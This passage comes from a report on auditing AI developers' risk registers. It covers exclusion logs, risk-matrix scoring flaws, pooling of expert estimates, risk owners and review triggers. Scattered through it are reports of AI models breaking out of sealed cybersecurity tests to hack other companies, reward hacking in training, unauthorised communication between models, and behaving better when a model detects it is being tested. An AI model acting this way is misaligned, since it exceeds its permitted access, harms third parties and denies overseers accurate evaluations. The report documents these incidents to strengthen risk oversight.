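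Measurability also influences what Anthropic tests first. Its threshold for automated research applies to fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but its evaluations currently cover only AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess". Another good reason is that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats sooner. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", but it has kept the threshold and revised its definition in April and July 2026.

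Other developers have included risks that are hard to measure. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covered harmful manipulation and, on an exploratory basis, misalignment. The announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025) described assessments that combine capability tests with a systematic search for risks and an explicit decision about whether they are acceptable. Meta's 2025 framework concentrated on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons, but the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control. Including a risk doesn't mean that a company understands it, but these examples show that developers can choose to include risks they can't measure well.

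### When measurability is a fair requirement

If a measurable claim is wrong, other people can show that it is. A threshold agreed in advance can force managers to act when they would prefer to wait. Without checks like these, staff time might go to whoever tells the most frightening story.

As Collman and colleagues argued about persuasion, a poorly understood risk isn't necessarily small. A rule that admits only measurable risks selects the ones people understand best, which may not be the worst.

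Measurability is a good criterion for deciding which risks get numerical thresholds and regular tests, but a poor one for deciding which risks a company records at all. An entry without a likelihood estimate can still have an owner, a severe scenario, a list of unknowns and a review date. This takes some staff time, but far less than a new set of evaluations.

### Reading the log of exclusions

The most direct test for displacement is to compare the risks a company excluded from its register with those it entered. Suppose the company behind the example register considered 96 risks, entered 60 and logged the other 36 as exclusions. In this invented table, "evidence" means incident records, test results or recorded expert estimates that could support a likelihood.

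| Type of risk | Considered | Entered | Share entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, with evidence | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Catastrophic, without evidence | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| Other, with evidence | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Other, without evidence | 20 | 8 | 40% |

The difference among catastrophic risks is unlikely to be luck. If the company had picked four of the 16 at random, it would have chosen at least three with evidence only about 3% of the time. But the risks without evidence probably include more far-fetched ideas, which a sensible company would reject anyway.

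The auditor therefore has to read the reasons for the 11 exclusions in the second row. Suppose five risks were excluded because they contradicted something the company had checked, four because they "cannot be scored", and two without a stated reason. The first five exclusions may be sound, but the company should reconsider the other six.

If there is no log, the auditor can try to rebuild one from workshop notes, emails and old drafts. The rebuilt log will be incomplete, and the absence of an original is worth reporting.

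### Comparing drafts with the approved version

Some risks disappear during editing and are never logged. The auditor should ask for the file's full version history, including comments, and compare the first complete draft with the version the board approved. Four hypothetical changes illustrate what the comparison might reveal.

| First draft | Approved version | Comment in the file | Likely cause |
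|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation, likelihood "unknown" | Deleted | "Add back when we can score it" | Scoring rule |
| "An agent could switch off a safeguard unnoticed for weeks" | "Oversight of agents continues to mature" | "Legal asked for softer wording" | Fear of litigation |
| Customers' agents pass one another harmful instructions | Deleted | "No team controls this" | No willing owner |
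| Loss of control, with six open questions | Same text as last year | "Ran out of time, carry over" | Committee time |

Each change could have an innocent explanation. A lawyer may have softened a sentence because it was inaccurate, and an editor may have deleted an entry because another already covered it. The auditor should ask whoever wrote the first draft whether the final text still describes the risk they had in mind. If lawyers withhold a draft as privileged, the auditor can still interview its author about the risk, and should record that the draft was unavailable.

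The same comparison works on public documents. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between framework versions, and warned that outsiders can't tell weakening from legitimate adaptation without a changelog and reasons for the changes. Even a changelog may not be enough, as the lost sentence on persuasion shows.

### Counting discussion time

Meeting minutes often list topics without recording how long each one took. The auditor may be able to work out the times from recordings, or can sit in on several meetings, although people may behave differently with an auditor in the room. Suppose the example company's risk committee meets every month for 90 minutes, or 1,080 minutes a year.

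| Group | Entries | Minutes in a year | Minutes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational, legal and commercial | 46 | 780 | 17 |
| Misuse and model behaviour | 10 | 246 | 25 |
| Catastrophic | 4 | 54 | 14 |

The committee spent 5% of its time on catastrophic risks, and less on each of them than on a typical commercial risk. This could be harmless if a separate safety committee discusses them every week. But TEPCO's head office gave a similar explanation for ignoring nuclear accidents, so the auditor should read the safety committee's records before accepting this one.

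Time is also a crude measure of attention. A ten-minute discussion that ends with someone withdrawing an agent's access to payments is worth more than an hour of general concern. Power would probably say that an auditor who counts minutes without asking what the committee decided makes the same mistake as the company, by focusing on what is easy to measure.

### Finding the entries without numbers

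The last test, which takes a few minutes, is to filter the register for entries with no likelihood estimate and ask what happens to them. Spreadsheets normally sort blank scores to the bottom, so a board that sees only the ten highest scores will never see a risk that nobody could estimate.

A register with no blanks should worry the auditor more. According to the log, nine of the example register's entries had no evidence to support a likelihood. Suppose only two of them, including loss of control, have a blank likelihood and the other seven have a score. The auditor should ask where those seven scores came from. If an employee chose 3 out of 5 because the form wouldn't accept "unknown", that score is a guess recorded as a measurement.

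### Why a low share proves nothing by itself

In the example register, 4 of the 60 entries (7%) are catastrophic. This percentage depends heavily on how the company divides its risks into rows, though it may seem low for a company whose products could cause mass casualties.

| Change to the register | Catastrophic entries | All entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 60 | 7% |
| Split biological weapons into 20 rows | 23 | 79 | 29% |
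| Merge the 46 operational, legal and commercial entries into 10 | 4 | 24 | 17% |

There is also no normal figure to compare with 7%. Even a much higher share could reflect secondary risk management if the company had added rows mainly to show regulators that it took catastrophes seriously.

A low share is a reason to run the other tests, and the conclusion depends on their results. If the company had given a specific, checkable reason for rejecting each of the 11 catastrophic risks that lacked evidence, four entries might be enough. In the invented case, the six exclusions with no good reason and the seven unsupported scores are much stronger evidence of displacement than the 7% share.

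## Checking how catastrophic entries are scored

A company can correctly identify a catastrophic risk and still rank it too low for anyone to act on it. The score usually determines which entries the board reads. Most organisations score risks with a risk matrix, a grid that ranks them by combining a likelihood level with a severity level. The most common version tends to rank rare disasters below routine faults.

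### The five-by-five matrix

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *General aviation policy framework appendix B* describes a typical scoring method, in which assessors rate likelihood and impact on five levels each and multiply the two ratings.

| Likelihood | Very low impact (1) | Low (2) | Medium (3) | High (4) | Very high (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (5) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
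| Likely (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Possible (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Unlikely (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Rare (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose the company behind the example register uses this grid and defines "rare" as a less than 1% chance per year. Suppose it has also replaced the mild scenario in its cyberattack entry, in which one company loses its network for a day, with an attack that cuts electricity across a large region for weeks. These figures are invented.

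| | Data-centre outage | Large-scale cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 90% | 0.5% |
| Loss if it happens | $1 million | $100 billion |
| Score | 5 × 2 = 10 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Expected yearly loss | $0.9 million | $500 million |

The expected yearly loss is the chance multiplied by the loss. The outage scores twice as high as the cyberattack, but the cyberattack's expected loss is more than 550 times the outage's.

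One cause is that the company multiplies the ratings as if they were quantities, when they are only ranks. A severity of 5 counts two and a half times as much as a severity of 2, although the loss here is 100,000 times larger. The other cause is the top severity band, which this company defines as "over $10 million", so a $20 million loss and a $100 billion loss both score 5. The ranking would be right for a $20 million loss, since a 0.5% chance of it costs only $100,000 a year on average. The bands probably suit the ordinary losses the company had in mind when it chose them.

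A rare risk can score at most 5 on this grid, and 15 of the 25 cells score higher. If the board reads only entries that score 10 or more, it will never see a rare catastrophe. An auditor should ask what the board's cut-off is and where the top severity band starts. A top band that starts at $10 million is a bad sign in a company whose threshold for catastrophe is $1 billion.

### Cox's results

The best-known critique is by the risk analyst Tony Cox. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of matrices and found four limitations:

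- **Poor resolution.** Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes.
- **Errors.** They can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. Where frequency and severity are negatively correlated, they can be "worse than useless", leading to worse-than-random decisions.
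- **Poor allocation of resources.** A company can't allocate money effectively among safety measures on the basis of the matrix's categories.
- **Ambiguous inputs and outputs.** Nobody can categorize severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and two users may rate the same risks in opposite ways.

Cox concluded that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements in them.

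A small example shows how a risk matrix can do worse than random. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's case, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity, so worse events are rarer. If the constant is 0.75 and each scale is divided into "low" and "high" at 0.5, a hazard with a severity of 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15. It counts as a medium risk because its severity is high, but frequency times severity is only 0.09. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and counts as a low risk, but its product is 0.14. With these numbers, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so choosing at random would do better than using the matrix.

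Vatanpour and colleagues expect this negative correlation in many real settings, because organisations have already worked to make their worst hazards rare. They tested a matrix on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood, where the correlation was strong (−0.81). The matrix separated low risks from medium ones correctly, although its low category covered a thousandfold range, as Cox would have predicted. Rankings were reversed only after the researchers added four hypothetical infections based on a curve fitted to the real data. They concluded that the fault was real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

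### Why a consistent matrix colours rare catastrophes green

Most matrices also have colours, with red for the highest priority and green for the lowest. Cox proved a theorem about them that matters more for catastrophes than the four general results. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains the theorem, gives three conditions for a sensible colouring:

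1. Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
2. Nobody can move from green to red by raising likelihood and impact together without passing through another colour.
3. Risks of equal size get the same colour, at least at the red and green extremes.

Cox showed that any matrix meeting all three must colour its entire lowest-likelihood row green, including the cell for the worst impact. The lowest-impact column must be green too, and the next row and column can't contain red.

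This is because the lowest likelihood band extends down to zero. The cell for rare catastrophes therefore includes some with a chance of one in a billion or less, whose expected loss is smaller than that of some trivial risks in the green corner. So the cell can't be red, and the second condition rules out yellow, which leaves green. A company that designs its matrix carefully could still report every rare catastrophe to its board as green.

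One solution is to give the lowest band a floor. If it runs from 0.001% to 0.2%, the cell no longer contains vanishingly small risks and the proof doesn't apply. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment has used such a floor. Officials generally needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, according to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). For deliberate attacks, they could instead rely on credible evidence that someone intended to attack and was capable of it, and that the country was vulnerable. An AI developer could use the same alternative for misuse risks, since evidence of intent is often easier to find than a frequency.

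In one place, the guidance also gives 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million. Mistakes like this are easy to make with small numbers, so auditors should recalculate every small percentage in a catastrophic entry.

### The case for keeping the matrix

Defenders of risk matrices mostly accept the critics' mathematics but argue that the critics overlook what matrices are for. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, writes that matrices keep workshops on track and promote discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. In a later article, Talbot compares the academic critiques to laboratory tests of a drug's lethal dose, which don't reflect how people use the drug. A poorly defined matrix studied without its inputs will look worse than one that experienced people use well.

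That defence is fair for a workshop but weaker for a register, because the board usually receives the rating without the discussion. There is also evidence that users make the mistakes Cox described in practice. A review of oil-industry papers, covered in JPT's *Risk management*, found that most of the papers had inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013) studied leisure and travel hazards and found that assessors may give the same hazard vastly different ratings.

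The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends a matrix as a coarse first sift, but tells staff not to use one as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues. It also warns that experts who know the matrix may lower a score by choosing estimates that attract less scrutiny from managers, and that an analyst can lower it by splitting one accident into several that each appear less risky. For example, if a catastrophe with a 0.6% chance were split into 20 rows of 0.03%, every row could drop a whole likelihood band while the total risk stayed the same. An auditor can check for splitting by adding up the likelihoods of related entries and scoring the total.

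### Products of three ratings

Some companies multiply three ratings. In Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, the chip company NVIDIA scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency is scored from 1 to 4. Each of the other four scores is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers for harm that is permanent, instantaneous, hidden or random.

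A hazard with a very low probability can't score more than 16 (1 × 4 × 4), even if it is permanent, instantaneous, hidden and random. A high-probability fault with the middle rating on everything else also scores 16 (4 × 2 × 2). The formula has no term for the number of people harmed, so one permanent injury and a million deaths could get the same severity.

An auditor should also check that scores are arithmetically possible. NVIDIA's template gives an example hazard, disinformation, a score of 49, which no combination of the permitted ratings produces. The template is only an illustration, but an impossible score in a real register would suggest that someone had chosen the score before rating the hazard.

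NVIDIA doesn't rely on this formula alone. A preliminary assessment rates each model from 1 to 5 on its use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings counts, so a low rating on one can't cancel a high rating on another. Frontier models get a 5 and need approval from an independent committee. NVIDIA wrote in 2025 that it was not developing any. Simkin and colleagues also say that the exact figure for an individual risk offers little insight and that comparisons between risks are more valuable, but the formula distorts those comparisons when a hazard is rare and enormous.

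### Irreversibility

Harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it within a meaningful time. Irreversibility is different from severity. If a fault wipes $1 billion worth of customer records, a company with backups may be able to restore them within a week, but it can't recall stolen model weights once copies are circulating.

A register should record what people could restore, how long that would take, and the last moment when someone could stop the harm. Britain's national assessment already includes recovery time in its summary of each risk, separately from the score.

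Whether a harm is reversible should affect which controls can lower an entry's remaining-risk score. Detection and response work well against a reversible harm, because the company can notice the problem, fix it and learn from it. Only controls that act while an irreversible harm can still be stopped will reduce the loss, so an auditor should question the remaining-risk score of an entry on stolen weights that relies mainly on an incident-response plan. Adding a point or two to the score for irreversibility would be much less useful, because a low likelihood rating could offset the extra points.

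### Uncertainty

Uncertainty is the spread of values that the evidence allows. The same risk may be described as "0.5% a year" or "between 0.01% and 5% a year", but the board can see how little the company knows only from the range. The entry should give a range for likelihood, with the period it covers, and another for severity.

The period that a likelihood score covers is easy to overlook. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious risks over two, because threats from attackers change faster. A 5% to 25% chance over five years is roughly 1% to 6% a year. A company that copied the UK's likelihood bands without the periods could misstate a likelihood by a factor of about five.

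Severity is better scored using several scenarios than one. British officials use a reasonable worst case that leaves out highly unlikely extremes. This is practical for planning ambulance services, but it excludes much of what an auditor of catastrophic risk wants to see. Hallett recommends scenarios "up to and beyond the reasonable worst case". The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on the Academy's review of the British method, also recommends using scenarios to explore uncertainty.

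The Ministry of Defence suggests using error bars to show uncertainty on a risk matrix. If a bar stretches from green to red, the company's priority should be to find out more. If the harm is irreversible, the company should act as if the risk is at the upper end of the bar until it knows more. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* reviews several other ways to display uncertainty, though the subject has received relatively little scientific attention.

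### Confidence

Confidence describes the quality of the evidence behind an estimate. People can be very confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have almost no confidence in an estimate that a new kind of attack has a 50% chance of working.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates confidence separately from likelihood. Confidence ranges from very low to very high, depending on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. On the likelihood scale, "very likely" means at least 90% and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. A risk register can do the same by adding a confidence field and a sentence of explanation, such as "low: three experts, wide disagreement, no test of the final step".

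Low confidence should never reduce a risk's priority. It is a reason to gather evidence and reassess the risk sooner. A confidence field would have kept the experts' caveat next to the figure of 200 deaths in Britain's scenario for new infectious diseases.

### Pooling expert estimates

The likelihood of an unprecedented risk usually comes from expert estimates, and how a company combines them can change the result more than the estimates themselves. Suppose three experts estimate the yearly chance of the cyberattack at 0.01%, 0.5% and 5%.

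| Method | Pooled estimate | Expected yearly loss from a $100 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.3% | about $0.3 billion |
| Median (the middle answer) | 0.5% | $0.5 billion |
| Mean (the average) | 1.8% | $1.8 billion |

The mean is the right choice if each expert is equally likely to have the correct picture of the world, because a one-in-three chance that the true figure is 5% alone contributes almost 1.7 percentage points to the overall probability. The median makes more sense if the highest answer is probably a mistake. The geometric mean is suitable if the experts share the same picture but each estimate is off by a random factor.

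Nobody can tell from the numbers alone which assumption is correct. The 5% estimate accounts for about 90% of the mean, so the auditor should read that expert's reasons first. A company that reports only the median would report the same 0.5% even if that expert had said 50%. On a grid with British-style bands for a single year, the median would fall in the second band (0.2% to 1%) and the mean in the third (1% to 5%), so using the mean instead of the median would raise the score from 10 to 15.

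The company should choose how to combine the individual estimates before it sees them, and it should keep every one. If it switched from the mean to the median after seeing the estimates, the auditor should ask why.

### Comparing the remedies

The easiest fix is to use logarithmic bands, in which each level is a fixed multiple of the one below, and to add the levels instead of multiplying them. The Ministry of Defence gives an example from shipping. If each level is ten times the one below, the outage scores 7, with a likelihood of 10% to 100% (level 5) and a loss of $1 million to $10 million (level 2). The cyberattack scores 10, with a likelihood of 0.1% to 1% (level 3) and a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion (level 7). The three-point gap implies that the cyberattack's expected loss is about 1,000 times larger, reasonably close to the true figure of roughly 550.

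These scales are still coarse, since risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100. People also misread them. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two online experiments with 2,699 people and found that a matrix wasn't always better than a paragraph of text. Labelling the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 helped people compare risks. Using larger cells for higher levels helped less. Britain has used such cells, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains, but its 2026 guide still numbers the levels from 1 to 5.

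A severity threshold is simpler and probably more important. Any entry with a credible scenario above the company's threshold for catastrophe goes to the board, whatever its likelihood or score. Britain's earlier guidance had a milder version, where officials used evidence-based judgement to decide how to plan for severe but less likely risks. The threshold would send only a handful of the example register's 60 entries to the board, so it would add little work. But it can't rank those entries, so a one-in-a-million risk would get the same treatment as a 5% one.

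Quantitative models can help with the ranking. A 2025 framework by Wisakanto and colleagues adapts probabilistic risk assessment, a technique from nuclear power and aerospace, to AI. Assessors trace the paths from an AI system to harm and estimate likelihood and severity in bands. A model for the cyberattack entry might have four inputs, which are invented for this example.

| Input | Central estimate | Range |
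|---|---|---|
| Groups that seriously try such an attack with the model each year | 10 | 3 to 30 |
| Chance that a group gets past the safeguards | 5% | 2% to 15% |
| Chance that it then breaks into the power network | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| Chance that the break-in causes a regional blackout lasting weeks | 10% | 3% to 30% |

Multiplying the central estimates gives 10 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 attacks a year, or an annual probability of about 0.5%. Multiplying all the low values gives 0.005%, and all the high values 40%, but the inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If the inputs are independent, their errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the result has a median of about 0.5%, a mean of 1.2% and a 90% range of 0.05% to 4.4%.

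An auditor can check much of this. Test results should support the 5% for safeguards, and grid engineers can comment on the last two rows. If a new AI model doubles the chance of breaking in, the total doubles too. The independence assumption is doubtful, because a group skilled enough to get past the safeguards is probably also better at attacking power networks. The total also excludes any path that isn't in the risk model.

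| Remedy | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic bands | Ranks the catastrophe above the outage | Large differences within a cell; easy to misread |
| Ranges | Show how little the company knows | Harder to sort into an order |
| Severity threshold | Gets every catastrophe to the board | Doesn't rank them |
| Quantitative model | Exposes each assumption to challenge | Takes time; omits unlisted paths |

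A developer could reasonably adopt the first three immediately and build models only for entries above the threshold.

### Do numbers for unprecedented events help?

Britain's health department once put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. Even this estimate is very uncertain, since three events in 100 years are statistically compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 9% a year. Past records are even less informative about an event that has never happened. Four years without an AI-enabled catastrophe would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a yearly chance above about 53%.

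Critics of numerical estimates can therefore say that 0.5% is a guess that looks like a measurement. Waiting won't soon settle which expert is right, because ten years without the cyberattack would favour the one who said 0.01% over the one who said 5% by only about 1.7 to 1. Boards also tend to remember a number and forget its caveats.

These are good objections to a single figure, but most of them also apply to words. A person who writes "rare" has also guessed at a probability, but readers can't see the guess. Cox's point about ambiguous inputs applies to verbal categories as much as to numbers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing such categories with full quantification. That goes too far for risks with almost no evidence, where extra precision would add nothing, but a wide range with a confidence rating is more honest than either "rare" or "0.5%".

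Numbers also let an auditor check whether a risk exceeds the developer's limit. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve developers scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The EU Code allows verbal estimates, so a developer could comply without numbers. But an auditor can't tell whether a "moderate" risk exceeds an "acceptable" level unless the developer has defined both.

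### Rescoring the cyberattack entry

The company in the example now rescores its cyberattack entry. Assume that the board reads only entries scoring 10 or more, and that the company's limit for any catastrophic risk is 0.1% a year.

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1 (rare) | 0.01%, 0.5% and 5% a year from three experts; median 0.5%, mean 1.8% |
| Severity | 5 (over $10 million) | $100 billion, with a range of $20 billion to $300 billion; hundreds of deaths |
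| Irreversibility | Not recorded | Engineers could restore power within weeks; nobody could reverse the deaths or recall the attack code |
| Confidence | Not recorded | Low: wide disagreement, and nobody has tested the last two steps |
| Expected yearly loss | Not recorded | $0.5 billion using the median, $1.8 billion using the mean |
| Priority | Score of 5; the board doesn't see it | The board reviews it because the harm exceeds $1 billion |

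The auditor asks the experts why they disagree. The one who said 0.01% assumed that grid operators could switch to manual control within a day, and the one who said 5% assumed that most could not. The company can check by asking the operators, which is much cheaper than running new model tests. If most can switch, and the highest estimate falls to 1%, the mean drops from 1.8% to 0.5%, which is still five times the company's limit. The board would then have to pay for stronger safeguards, restrict the model or explain why it accepts the risk.

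## Checking owners, review dates and updates after new evidence

After rescoring, the example company's cyberattack entry shows a risk well above the company's limit. Someone now has to report this to the board, carry out the board's decision and correct the estimate when new evidence arrives. The register's owner, review-date and version-history fields give some idea of whether this will happen, but an auditor has to compare them with what people did.

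### What an owner must be able to do

The owner of a catastrophic entry should be one named person with enough authority and money to reduce the risk. "The safety team" doesn't qualify, because each member can assume that a colleague is dealing with it. An analyst who maintains the register but has no power to reduce the risk doesn't qualify either. The owner of the entry on theft of model weights, for example, needs the power to withdraw people's access to the weights, a budget for security work and a direct route to the board if other managers refuse to cooperate.

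An auditor can learn a lot from a short interview with an entry's owner, held before the owner rereads the entry. The auditor can ask, for example, what the owner could stop today without anyone's approval and what they last spent on the risk. Some listed owners will not know before the interview that they own an entry.

People may overstate their authority, so the auditor should also ask for a past decision in which the company gave something up to reduce the risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two such decisions. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the assigned task. In April, it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month so that staff could repair them. An auditor would ask who made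 these decisions and whether the same people own the corresponding entries in the risk register.

Published frameworks give outsiders little information about ownership. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they had a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The frameworks also didn't make clear who made the final decision or who had a veto. A company may have settled this in internal documents, but an auditor shouldn't assume that it has.

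A company should not pay risk owners more for low scores, because owners often propose the scores themselves and lowering a score is much easier than reducing the risk. It can pay them for making the company safer if somebody else has verified the work, such as a filter that outside testers failed to get past, and if someone other than the owner approves any reduction in the score. The auditor can read the bonus terms and check whether scores tend to fall shortly before bonuses or board meetings.

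### Risks that fall between teams

The break-ins during security tests in 2026 show how a risk can end up with no owner. Anthropic wrote the instructions for its tests, which told the models they had no internet access. Irregular, an outside testing company, supplied the test environments, which did have internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the open connection until late July.

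The same fault affected another developer. Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked a company during testing. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as calling it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". Either developer could have left the risk out of its register because the supplier handled the network settings.

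Warnings can also fail to reach the right people within a single company. According to Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI acknowledged in its report that an internal team saw the company's models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated it as significant.

An auditor can find such gaps by following a hazard from cause to harm and asking each team along the way who would stop it. Suppose the evaluation team in the example company says the supplier controls the network. The purchasing team says the security team checks suppliers. The security team says test environments are not its responsibility because they contain no company data. All three may be describing their jobs correctly, yet nobody owns the risk of a break-in.

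The company should give such a risk one owner and list what each other team must contribute. The owner should be an employee even when a supplier controls the likely fault. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is also a good rule for assigning owners to register entries.

### How often to review an entry

Gomez and colleagues put major model releases about 110 days apart, based on a 2024 figure from the research group Epoch AI, so a yearly review would span about three releases. The pace in 2026 looks faster. Anthropic's reports from February to September name at least eight new models, or at least one a month: Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 (also released as Fable 5, with stronger safeguards), Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Some of these were smaller upgrades or had restricted access, so the two figures aren't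 directly comparable. Even so, the EU Code's 12-month assessment, which concerns a company's general framework, would be too slow for a register entry on a catastrophic risk.

Waiting for a release also makes the review late, because staff use models before customers do. Anthropic's August risk report covers a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz notes the company intends to use only internally. Reviews tied to public releases would never cover it. Better triggers include a new model entering internal use, agents getting new permissions, a safeguard failing a test, and an incident or near miss at this company or another.

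Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, because models and attack methods keep changing, while assurance about governance lasts longest. An entry that relies on a classifier should therefore be reviewed more often than one that relies on the board's approval of launches.

One weakness of event-based review is that staff must decide which events count. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), Anthropic said it was "likely" to redo its analysis for training runs that could plausibly change the result. This is a sensible trigger, but a busy team could too readily decide that a run doesn't meet it.

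The other weakness is that people can't review an event until someone notices it. In August 2026 Anthropic found a break-in that had happened in January. Its July search had covered 141,006 test runs and found six that involved break-ins. Someone reading 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

A calendar review should therefore include searching for missed events as well as rereading the entries. Anthropic later did such a search on a large scale. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. A company could run a smaller search every quarter.

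### Testing updates in both directions

The auditor can also work from events to entries, as in the test for missing risks, to check whether new evidence prompts a review of the register. The auditor collects the events, including other developers' disclosures, before looking at the register's history. For each event, the auditor decides which entry it bears on and looks for a dated change or a dated decision that no change was necessary.

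In this invented example, the auditor finds 12 such events between January and September 2026. The company had agreed beforehand that 30 days was a reasonable limit for updating the register. In an emergency, though, staff should stop the dangerous activity the same day.

| Month | Event | When the register responded |
|---|---|---|
| January | A court ruling raises the likely cost of copyright suits | 11 days |
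| February | A new model finds far more software flaws than the last one | 19 days |
| March | A power failure closes a data centre for a day | 6 days |
| March | Outside testers get past the biological-weapons classifier | 9 days |
| April | A model reaches the internet from a supposedly sealed test, and an engineer stops it | Never |
| May | A supplier delays a delivery of chips | 14 days |
| June | Agents get access to the company's own code | Never |
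| June | Criminals use the model to write scam messages | 27 days |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose break-ins during tests | Never |
| August | A thief steals a contractor's password to a system near the model weights | 4 days |
| August | A model behaves better when it can tell that it is in a test | After the auditor asked |
| September | A product team gives agents a payment card | After the auditor asked |

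Seven of the 12 events (58%) reached the register in time. The audit prompted late updates for two more. Managers may prefer to include these and report nine events (75%), but without the audit the register would probably still omit them.

If the 12 events were a random sample from a longer list, the true share handled on time could be anywhere from about 32% to 81%. The pattern is more informative than the percentage, because all five failures concern what AI agents might do by themselves, and the register handled the other seven events on time. If the failures had been spread at random, the chance of their falling on exactly those five events would be 1 in 792. This figure exaggerates the strength of the evidence because the auditor noticed the pattern after seeing the results, but the pattern is still a good reason to interview the owner of the loss-of-control entry.

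The reasons why the three events never reached the register are also worth recording. Managers might say that the April test did no harm, that the July break-ins happened at other companies, and that no team thought it was responsible for reassessing the agents' access to code. The first two are poor reasons for having no record at all, and the third is an ownership problem.

The auditor then works in the other direction, from changed entries to the evidence behind them. Suppose the four catastrophic entries changed eight times in 2026 before the audit began. Three changes followed events in the table, and three only moved the review date. The other two lowered a likelihood score. One of these, for theft of model weights, came a week before a board meeting, with the comment "controls maturing". The auditor should ask for a test result or completed security work that predates the change. If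 neither exists, the old score should go back in.

Working backwards can also expose evidence that is now out of date. In a March 2026 review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. An early version of the model had broken into outside systems during a test in January, but nobody knew this at the time of the review. The discovery doesn't contradict METR, which was referring to public use. But if a register entry cites an absence of incidents, its owner should reconsider the score when an older incident comes to light.

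### Edits that don't count as updates

A changed date shows only that someone opened the file. An edit should count as an update only if it changes the company's view of the risk or its response to that risk, or records why new evidence changed neither.

| Edit to an entry | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The review date moves from June to December and the text stays the same | No |
| "Agents may cause harm" becomes "agents could cause harm" | No |
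| "No change after the July break-ins: our tests run offline, and the network team confirmed this on 3 August" | Yes |
| The likelihood doubles, with a link to a new test | Yes |
| The owner changes because the previous one left | Only for ownership; the risk still needs a review |

If the audit counted cosmetic edits, the company in the example could change the review date on all 60 entries in ten minutes and report that it had reviewed its whole register.

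Auditors still have to read small edits because some are important. Three days after publishing its April risk update, Anthropic issued a list of corrections. One added page numbers, and another clarified that testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system rather than the whole system. The second correction changed only a few words and no rating, but it should have made anyone relying on the monitoring as a control slightly less confident in it.

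### Whether near misses change risk assessments

Research on airlines suggests that people learn from near misses only some of the time. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger. The study measured later safety, not written risk assessments, so it is indirect evidence about registers.

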